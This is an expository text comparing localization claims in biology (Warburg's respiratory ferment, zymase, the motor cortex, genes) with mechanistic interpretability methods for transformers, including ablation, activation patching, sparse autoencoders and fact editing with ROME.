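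Otto Warburg explained respiration, in which cells use oxygen to burn food, by a single iron-containing catalyst that he called the respiratory ferment. In *Award ceremony speech*, given at Warburg's Nobel Prize ceremony, Hammarsten (1931) called the ferment the "primus motor" of combustion in cells. But biochemists gradually realized that a long chain of enzymes carries out respiration, as *Amazing structure of respirasome* recounts. Warburg's ferment is the link that reacts with oxygen. *Warburg effect(s)* identifies it as cytochrome *a*₃ and counts five iron proteins in the chain.

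After biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, many of them assumed that each visible trait had its own gene. William Bateson and his colleagues soon crossed two white-flowered sweet peas and got purple offspring, which showed that purple colour needs at least two genes. Beadle and Ephrussi's work on flies showed that eye colour also depends on more than one gene. Many genes also affect several traits, so genes and traits do not correspond one to one.

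Zymase and the respiratory ferment did not fail as badly as Gall's faculties. By the grades used for the other claims, Warburg's ferment survived, because it was absorbed into a larger mechanism. In both cases, the direct localization of a whole process in one enzyme failed. Bechtel and Richardson use fermentation as an example of how a linear sequence, and then an integrated system, can replace a direct localization. Bechtel (1986), in *Building interlevel pathways*, adds that an explanation must include the organization biochemists discovered in the 1930s as well as the reactions, because that organization coordinates them. These cases are also more instructive than Gall's because Buchner and Warburg were excellent experimenters.

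### A narrow function, measured separately

A localization claim can be tested only if someone can measure the function independently of the part. Sumner could measure how fast urea broke down without assuming anything about his crystals, so he might have found that they were inert. Gall's claims about mental faculties weren't testable in this way. If a gentle man had a large organ of destructiveness, a phrenologist could say that his organ of benevolence kept it in check. Early geneticists had a related problem, because their only evidence of a gene for white flowers was the white flowers it was supposed to explain. They could infer from breeding ratios how many genes differed between two plants, but not what any of those genes did.

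The function also has to be narrow. Buchner could measure fermentation well. In one trial he found at least 1.2 grams more alcohol than the yeast had contained at the start. But he had reason to suspect that the process was too complicated for one enzyme. The botanist Carl von Nägeli had pointed out that the usual enzymes only split substances with water, which simple chemicals can do too. Fermentation breaks the bonds between carbon atoms more completely than any other method could at the time. Buchner therefore left open whether zymase belonged with the known enzymes. In a footnote he contrasted fermentation with the breakdown of urea, which water alone can bring about at 120°C. Sumner later chose that reaction, partly because it was simple.

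A function can also sound narrower than it is. Making the brown pigment in a fly's eyes takes a chain of reactions, even though "the fly's eyes contain a brown pigment" sounds as simple as "urea breaks down".

### Removing, poisoning and stimulating

When an animal loses an ability along with a part, researchers usually infer that the part was necessary for the ability in that animal and under those conditions. This inference fails if the operation had other effects. Removing a patch of cortex may also cut nerve fibres that pass underneath it. Distant regions that used to receive signals from the patch may also work badly for a while, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow called diaschisis.

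If researchers remove a brain region and wait for the animal to recover, the effects on distant regions diminish, but other regions have time to take over the lost function. Briefly silencing the region avoids this takeover, but the animal is then tested when the distant effects are strongest. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues in Ölveczky's laboratory used a drug to silence the motor cortex of trained rats, which then performed their lever routine badly, even though rats can perform it after the same region is permanently removed. They concluded that suddenly silencing the cortex disturbs other circuits that can run the skill without it once they have adjusted.

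Poisons can also mislead in a simpler way, by killing through a different mechanism from the one being studied. Carbon monoxide blocks the respiratory ferment, but it kills people by preventing their blood from carrying oxygen. Warburg (1931), in *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, explains that the gas binds to the iron in blood at pressures far from those that would stop respiration in cells.

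When stimulating a part of the brain produces a movement, researchers usually infer that activity there is sufficient for the movement. Fritsch and Hitzig used weak currents to keep the stimulus from spreading. But in 2009 Mark Histed and colleagues watched individual nerve cells in the cortex of mice and cats during stimulation, and found that even weak currents excited scattered cells, some of them millimetres away, because the current acts on fibres near the electrode. Stimulation and removal both affect fibres that only pass through the part being tested. A second result does not rule out this error if it comes from a method with the same fault.

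Both methods start by changing the part. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed that investigators should also change the activity and observe the part. By his criterion of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity, and making the system perform the activity changes the part. Evarts provided the second kind of evidence for the motor cortex when he recorded from its cells while monkeys moved their wrists. Recording of this kind guards against errors due to damage because it leaves the part intact.

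The criterion can still include the wrong parts. Stopping someone's heart stops mental arithmetic, and difficult arithmetic makes the heart beat faster, but the heart does not calculate. Experimenters also cannot produce an activity directly. To make a monkey reach, they have to show it a light or offer it juice, and some cells may respond to the light or juice instead of the reach.

### Putting the part back, or taking it out

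Rescue helps to rule out collateral damage, as the gland grafts did, because the operation's other effects are still present when the ability returns. But a substitute can sometimes restore the ability, as HisB did in bacteria that could not finish making serine. Rescue also gives no information about parts that were never missing. An engine that stops when a mechanic removes a spark plug will run again when he puts it back, but removing and replacing the fuel pump would have the same result.

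Activity in isolation is better evidence that the part itself performs the function, provided that the preparation contains only that part. Buchner's juice contained other material too. It was more than 10 percent dry matter, and so much of it coagulated when boiled that it almost set solid. He had fairly thoroughly ruled out living cells as the cause, since the juice still fermented sugar after passing through a filter that holds back yeast, and also in the presence of chloroform. So he had separated the contents of the cells from the cells, but had not isolated any one component of those contents. When he used alcohol to precipitate the active substance, the resulting powder barely dissolved in water, and the filtered liquid did not ferment sugar.

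A truly isolated part may also do things it seldom does at home, as purified enzymes do.

### Double dissociation

If damage to region A impairs reading but not speech, A may serve reading specifically, or both tasks may depend on one shared resource that reading needs more of. Suppose reading needs 80 percent of the resource and speech needs 40 percent. Damage that leaves 60 percent would then abolish reading and spare speech. No amount of damage to this resource could abolish speech and spare reading. If damage to region B does that, a single shared resource cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

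By 1881, the evidence that the motor cortex controls movement included a comparison with damage to another area. That year, as Bechtel notes, Hermann Munk localized basic visual processes in the occipital lobe because damage there impaired sight. Damage to the motor cortex impaired movement instead. Fischer's yeast and almond extracts show the same pattern in chemistry, since each split a compound that the other did not.

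A double dissociation shows that two functions depend on different things, but not that either depends on only one part. In Mendel's peas, a change in one gene makes the seeds green but leaves them round, while a change in another makes them wrinkled but leaves them yellow. Colour and shape depend on different genes, but each may still need many others. The two functions also need not have separate parts. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial network that read words. Damage in one place impaired concrete words more, and damage in another impaired abstract words more, although neither place was dedicated to one kind of word.

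### Agreement between methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several at least partly independent procedures lead to it. He sees robustness as what scientists' ways of telling the real from the illusory have in common. A review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews connects the idea with Donald Campbell's "triangulation".

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if a claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. One positive result then multiplies the odds on the claim by four, so a claim that started at odds of 1 to 4 reaches even odds. If the methods err independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1. If they always err together, the second result adds nothing and the odds stay even.

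Using different equipment does not guarantee this kind of independence. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish it from the use of different materials, assumptions or theories. They show that evidence from several sources can support a claim less than evidence from one. Suppose each of two results occurs 60 percent of the time if the claim is true and 40 percent if it is false, but both occur 20 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent if it is false. Then either result alone favours the claim, but the two together count against it.

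The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has suggested a more practical rule, that a further method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of this rule for theoretical models, but the rule suits experiments on glands rather well. Tying a dog's pancreatic duct and grafting pieces of the pancreas under the skin each ruled out a different rival explanation of the diabetes, even though both were operations on the same organ.

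### Other species and missing cases

Replication in other species makes it less likely that a result was an accident of one animal or strain. It can also show where a claim stops holding. Dogs, for example, could walk without the cortex that monkeys needed. But replication does not show that a part works alone, because species that share a whole chain of enzymes also share every link in it. Warburg could point out that iron occurs in all cells, but in 1925 David Keilin found cytochrome, another set of iron pigments, in animals, yeast and higher plants.

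Repeating a study also does not help if investigators choose the cases in the same biased way each time. Gall looked for striking people with striking heads. Mendel chose traits with two clearly different forms, which was sensible because he wanted to count offspring. But geneticists who generalized from such traits were using the ones whose forms were most likely to differ by a single gene. Human height, by contrast, varies continuously, and variants at thousands of places in the genome affect it.

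Only one of these eight claims, one gene–one enzyme, received a deliberate test for selection bias, meaning an attempt to estimate what the usual method misses. Horowitz and Leupold ran that test with temperature-sensitive mutants, but Atwood and Mukai objected that these mutants were a biased sample too.

### Scoring the eight claims

The table scores each claim on the evidence available in the year given, when people could still reasonably dispute the claim. The pancreas represents the hormone claims, and urease represents the enzyme claims. "Partly" means that the evidence was incomplete or met only half of the condition.

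| Marker | Motor cortex, 1881 | Pancreas, 1893 | Urease, 1930 | Gene–enzyme, 1951 | Gall, 1819 | Zymase, 1905 | Warburg, 1931 | Gene–trait, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow function, measured separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agreement between methods | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Interventions in both directions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
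| Rescue | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Activity of the isolated part | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Double dissociation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Replication across species | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test for selection bias | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

If a "yes" counts two points and a "partly" counts one, the successes score between 8 and 11, while Gall scores 0, zymase 5, gene–trait 6 and Warburg 9. The successes all score far above Gall, but Warburg scores higher than the motor cortex. Another scorer could reasonably change several entries by one step, so small differences between the totals mean little.

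The first row separates the two groups best. Three of the successes had a narrow function that could be measured separately, and none of the failures did. The exception among the successes is gene–enzyme, because Beadle's group usually inferred a missing enzyme from what a mutant needed to grow. People could look for this marker when the claims were new, and some did. Buchner worried about fermentation's complexity, and a textbook of the time called zymase an enzyme "or mixture of enzymes".

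Rescue, double dissociation and the elimination of rival explanations were also visible early, but interventions in both directions were not. At first, every claim except Gall's had evidence that changing the part changed the function. Investigators had hardly begun to test the reverse, by engaging the function and observing the part. In the motor cortex, for example, good recordings from single cells during movement came about ninety years after the first experiments.

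### Warburg's strong experiments

Warburg could not isolate his ferment, whose iron makes up about one ten-millionth of the cell's weight. Instead he used the fact that carbon monoxide stops respiration in the dark and that light restores it, by splitting the gas from the iron. Each wavelength restores respiration to the extent that the ferment absorbs it. If *W* is the increase in respiration and *i* is the number of light quanta supplied, the ferment's absorption *β* at two wavelengths has the ratio

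*β*₁/*β*₂ = (*W*₁/*i*₁) ÷ (*W*₂/*i*₂)

For example, if blue light increases respiration by 20 units and the same number of yellow quanta increases it by 2, the ferment absorbs blue light ten times as strongly as yellow light.

Warburg and his colleagues measured 31 points of the spectrum in this way, and the result matched the spectrum of a haemin, a compound of the same family as the iron pigment in blood. To check the method, they applied it to a known haemin in a test tube and recovered the correct spectrum. The experiments also corrected Warburg's earlier view. *The Background to Otto Warburg's Conception of the "Atmungsferment"* describes how he first thought of the ferment as a complex of iron and colloid, and gradually came to see it as a specific protein with a haem group.

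The experiments were strong evidence that this pigment exists and that respiration needs it. But cyanide, carbon monoxide and light all acted on the same iron, so their agreement was not evidence about other parts of respiration. Blocking any one step stops the whole pathway, as with enzymes A, B and C. An experimenter who blocks only the last step will therefore get the same result whether that step is the entire process or one stage of many.

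Warburg had two warnings. First, he could not get the cell's fuel to react with iron in a test tube without adding another, unknown ferment to activate the fuel. Time reported in 1931 that he had disputed with the chemist Heinrich Wieland for ten years over whether respiration needs iron. By then Warburg accepted that the fuel undergoes some activation before the iron attacks it, much as Wieland had proposed. Second, living cells contained three other iron pigments, which changed state when the cells had no oxygen. This was evidence in Craver's other direction, because the experimenter changed respiration and observed the parts. Warburg thought an unusual excess of activated fuel might explain the pigments' change, but he left open whether respiration was "a simple iron catalysis" or "a four-fold one".

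### The motor cortex and Brown-Séquard

The motor cortex has the lowest score of the four successes, mainly because nobody could isolate it or put it back. Moving a leg is an effect on something outside the cortex, so a piece of cortex in a dish couldn't do it even if it does in the dog. The "no" for isolation therefore isn't evidence against the claim. A missing result should count against a claim only if the test was possible.

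The table should list a "yes" for rescue only if the investigator first established a loss and then measured recovery in a way that hope could not influence. The pancreas grafts in dogs met both conditions, but Brown-Séquard's injections met neither, so the recoveries people reported after them don't justify a "yes".

### Eight cases chosen with hindsight

Everyone who scores these claims today knows how they turned out, and this can influence what looks "narrow" or "independent". The eight claims are also well-known cases with good records, not a random sample. Researchers quietly dropped many other localization claims within a few years, and those left less to study.

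There are also too few cases to prove much. If three yeses fell at random on four successes and four failures, all three would land on successes one time in 14. Among eight independent rows with three yeses each, the chance of this happening in at least one row is about 45 percent. The real rows differ in their number of yeses and are not independent, but counting yeses still cannot establish that a narrow function matters. The better reason to believe it is that we can see how assuming a broad function misled Buchner and Warburg. Even so, a sceptic could fairly say that a claim about a narrow function asserts less and so is less likely to be overturned.

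The successes may also have involved systems that were easier to take apart. A gland releases its hormone into the blood, and urease dissolves in water. By contrast, the biochemist Peter Mitchell describes the respiratory chain as a water-insoluble complex whose carriers work in series. The evidence for urease may look better partly because urease is soluble.

Bechtel recounts that after the nineteenth-century successes in localizing brain functions, many investigators came to agree with the psychologist Karl Lashley that basic sensory and motor processing had definite places, but that memory depended on large association areas and performance declined with the amount of cortex lost, wherever it was. Later lesion studies and recordings from single cells localized much more than Lashley expected. But the motor cortex is close to the brain's output, so an experimenter can stimulate one spot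 and see one leg move. A claim about memory made with equal care in 1870 would have been much harder to test.

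## How is a function localized in a trained neural network?

Minkowski could see where a dog's pancreas began and ended before he cut it out. Researchers can inspect every number in a trained neural network, but they have to decide which numbers make up a part. They also have to define the function, usually with a set of test inputs, and then intervene to test whether the part performs it. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and most of it is on transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots.

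### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For each token in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's numbers separately. GPT-2 small, a much-studied early model, has 144 attention heads.

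Heads and MLPs both add their output to the stream. If *h*₀ is the list at the start, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the list after *n* layers as

*hₙ* = *h*₀ + the sum of all head and MLP outputs in layers 1 to *n*

if we ignore some rescaling along the way. Because this is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single head contributed to it.

A localization claim can name a layer, an attention head, a neuron (a single number inside an MLP) or a direction. The numbers a network computes for a given input are its activations, and a list of n activations is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the activations, such as three parts of the first to one part of the second. Neurons are natural candidates for parts because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Nothing similar singles out individual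 entries in the residual stream, so any direction in it might matter.

### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

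Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere with one another. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the five directions are, in order, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can filter out the false readings by ignoring anything below, say, 0.5. But if the first and third features are both present at that strength, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for the absent second feature between them is 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together.

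If large language models do the same, a single neuron is usually the wrong unit to assign a function to. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of which is zeros, and then rebuilds *h* from it. Training minimizes

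‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ* Σ |*zᵢ*|

where *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many entries or large ones. Each entry of *z* has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its random starting values and its size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries that differed only in their starting values, and found that just 30 percent of the features were the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that many features can be broken down further.

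Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur from one training run to the next carry most of the useful signal. The other features tend to come from groups of directions that also recur, but each run divides these groups up differently. A claim about such a group may therefore be safer than a claim about one feature in it. Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a fairly small number of neurons can account for a behaviour.

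A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The components can be attention heads, MLPs, neurons or features. A claim about a circuit is a complex localization because it divides the behaviour among several parts.

### Ablation

To ablate part of a network, a researcher overwrites that part's activations while the network runs. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their average over many prompts, and resample ablation with their values on another prompt.

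Zero ablation is most like removing a piece of cortex or deleting a gene. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head always adds roughly the same amount to the residual stream, later layers have been trained with that amount present and may malfunction without it, even if the head has nothing to do with the task. This is similar to diaschisis, in which a brain injury disturbs distant regions.

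Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever stays the same across the prompts and remove what varies. The closest biological equivalent of mean ablation might be a castrated bird with an implant that releases a constant dose of testosterone. Such a bird can show the effects of changes in testosterone level, but not the effects of having testosterone at all.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems essential, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems useless. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated methods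 failed to find the whole circuit in such models. The methods used resampling, but the answer key was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues corrected the key, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

Network ablation is in some respects much cleaner than surgery. A researcher can overwrite what one component sends to just one other, without the equivalent of cutting fibres that only pass through the area. The weights, the numbers set by training, also stay fixed during the test, so the network can't relearn a task as Leyton and Sherrington's apes did.

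### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure in three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
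3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved activation from the clean run.

They measure the result with the logit difference (*LD*), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalized patching effect is

(*LD* patched − *LD* corrupted) ÷ (*LD* clean − *LD* corrupted)

An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means that it did nothing.

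The choice of prompts determines what function the test measures. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the result. Some researchers add random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping it. When Zhang and Nanda tested a larger version of GPT-2 on factual questions, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping names. They recommend swapping because noise may put the network into states it never normally enters.

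Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is resample ablation again. This tests whether a component is necessary, while patching from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If a later component needs the right signal from both A *and* B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. If the right signal from A *or* B is enough, restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one does no harm. The isozymes of *E. coli* are an example of the second case.

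Restoring an activation resembles a rescue experiment such as Berthold's grafts, but the restored activation already includes the results of everything the network computed before it. It is therefore more like feeding arginine to a mould that can't make its own. The mould grows whichever earlier step in making arginine has failed, so its growth doesn't show which step that was.

### The faithfulness score, with an example

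To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it. Let *m* be some measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness is

*F* = (*m* circuit − *m* ablated) ÷ (*m* full − *m* ablated)

where "circuit" means that only the circuit is intact, "ablated" means that nothing is, and "full" means the whole model. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

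In a hypothetical network, three components add the following amounts to the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The last column gives each component's average contribution over prompts about landmarks in many cities.

| Component | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | −2 | 1 |

C contributes 2 towards "Paris" whatever the prompt. Restoring A in the Colosseum run gives 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, so the patching effect of A is (4 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. B's effect is 0.25 and C's is 0.

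Suppose someone claims that A is the whole circuit. The next table gives this circuit's faithfulness under each kind of ablation, and the last column gives the faithfulness when C is included.

| Ablation | Everything ablated | Only A intact | *F* of A | *F* of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Resample (Colosseum) | −2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

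The score for A ranges from 0.50 to 0.75 in the same network, depending on the method. Zero ablation would also justify adding C to the circuit, but the other two methods would not. Both results are correct because the methods test different functions. C helps the model say "Paris", but it doesn't help the model tell the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness score was 0.956 with mean ablation but 0.644 with resampling, so a faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report which ablation they used. Scores can also exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer.

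### Backups and altered inputs

In the example, the components' contributions simply add up, so removing A lowers the total by as much as restoring it raises it. In real networks, when a component fails, other heads often change their output and compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70 percent of the loss. Without backup, replacing A's contribution of 3 with −3 lowers the total by 6, or 0.75 of the difference between the two prompts. With a 70 percent backup, the total falls by only 1.8, or about 0.23 of the difference, so A looks unimportant.

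*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a second score for how much performance the model loses when researchers remove the circuit and leave everything else intact. High faithfulness with a low removal score suggests that the circuit can perform the task but that the model has other ways to perform it.

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion. They compared circuits of equal size by how often each gave the same answers as the intact model on new prompts. For circuits found by automated methods, a faithfulness score based on output probabilities ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

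This is good evidence that altered inputs can distort the score. But Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so their standard could be distorted in the same way. Two circuits that give the same answers may also compute them differently.

### Steering and weight editing

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, usually in the residual stream, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Like electrical stimulation of the cortex, it tests sufficiency, and too strong an intervention may produce effects that never occur in normal use. But its effect spreads more like that of an injected hormone. Every later layer receives the altered stream, but only components whose weights are sensitive to that direction respond, much as only cells with the right receptor respond to a hormone.

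Researchers have found a direction that makes a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this finding doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Similarly, finding that insulin injections lower blood sugar could not show that nothing else lowers it.

Weight editing changes the weights themselves, for example by altering one MLP so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The nearest biological intervention is a mutation, because the edit is permanent and affects every input that uses those weights. But a researcher can calculate the edit in advance, whereas geneticists who used X-rays could not choose which mutations they got.

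A successful edit is weak evidence of where the model originally stored the fact. The edited layer might now perform a function that another layer used to perform, much as HisB can substitute for a missing enzyme. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that correctly identifying a mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

### Mechanisms in the philosophers' sense

Several authors have recently applied the philosophy of mechanisms to these methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, start from Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism by its parts, operations and organization. A circuit seems to fit this definition well, with its components as the parts and its connections as the organization. The operations are harder to identify, because a list of heads and connections doesn't explain what each head does.

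Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The usual faithfulness score measures only behavioural faithfulness. They find it strange that explanatory faithfulness is so difficult, since researchers can measure every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which no physiologist can do.

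Their account assumes that each model has one ideal explanation that other explanations should match. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the related idea that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real level, and the most useful level depends on the question. If Williams and colleagues are right, two sparse autoencoders that divide a model differently have not necessarily failed.

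They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a localization claim, the first is the location and the second is part of the function, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, steering may show that a direction affects what a model writes about bridges, but not whether the direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, bridges in general or San Francisco. Accepting several decompositions doesn't remove this problem, because each still has to predict what happens when someone changes the parts it names.

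## Which network localizations have held up so far?

The best-known localization claims about transformers are only a few years old, so any judgment of them is provisional. But experiments on networks take far less time to repeat than experiments on dogs, and researchers have already seriously tested at least four of these claims. Those four concern stored facts, attention heads that copy repeated text, a circuit that picks the right name, and the features that sparse autoencoders find.

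### A few neurons for each fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact a model knows. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value *a* in small steps and added up the effect on *P*, the probability of the correct answer. If only that neuron changes, the score is

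*a* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*ta*) d*t* = *P*(*a*) − *P*(0)

which is the probability the model loses when a researcher zero-ablates the neuron.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored high on most rewordings of a fact. They found 4.13 per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent.

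Two of these results are less impressive than they look. Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the small number was not a discovery. The suppression test nearly repeats the scoring, since both measure what happens when neurons' activations go to zero. Better evidence came from sentences they collected from the web. The neurons were much more active on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on those that mentioned only the first (0.485 against 0.019 on average).

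In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. The method traced the singular words "this" and "that" to one neuron in BERT, and the plural words "these" and "those" to another, as neatly as it had traced facts. Finding a few neurons this way therefore doesn't show that they hold knowledge. Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing such neurons shifts the probabilities but seldom changes which answer is most likely.

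A small test in *Darkness Visible* (April 2026) is more damaging. It repeats the scoring on 20 prompts, in one layer with 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons made the correct answer 8 percentage points more likely on average, when it should have become less likely. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. But Dai and colleagues had found almost no overlap between unrelated facts, and 20 prompts are too few to show why the results differ.

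### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts in the middle layers rather than the top ones. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave the 48-layer GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's name, and restored some of the network's activations to their values without the noise.

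Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring a single MLP layer has little effect, so the MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, which means the evidence pointed to a band of layers from the start.

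Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs detect the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a weight matrix *W* in one MLP as a memory that turns a key, the list of activations for a subject, into a value, the list of numbers that the MLP adds to the stream. To give the key *k* a new value *v*, ROME changes the matrix to roughly

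*W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. A key at right angles to *k* still gets its old value, because its product with *k*ᵀ is zero. Keys for similar subjects are not at right angles to each other, so ROME also uses statistics about typical keys to limit the side effects. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

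Tracing had pointed to a location, and an edit at that location worked. Many readers took this as two methods agreeing.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked fact by fact whether tracing results agreed with editing success. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found many whose strongest effect was well outside the layers that people usually edit. If tracing shows where a fact is, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and for most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

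These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. They also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across these combinations of method and task, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

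This weakens Meng and colleagues' test more than their theory. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and if so, edits should work in many places. But a successful edit in one place would then be no evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

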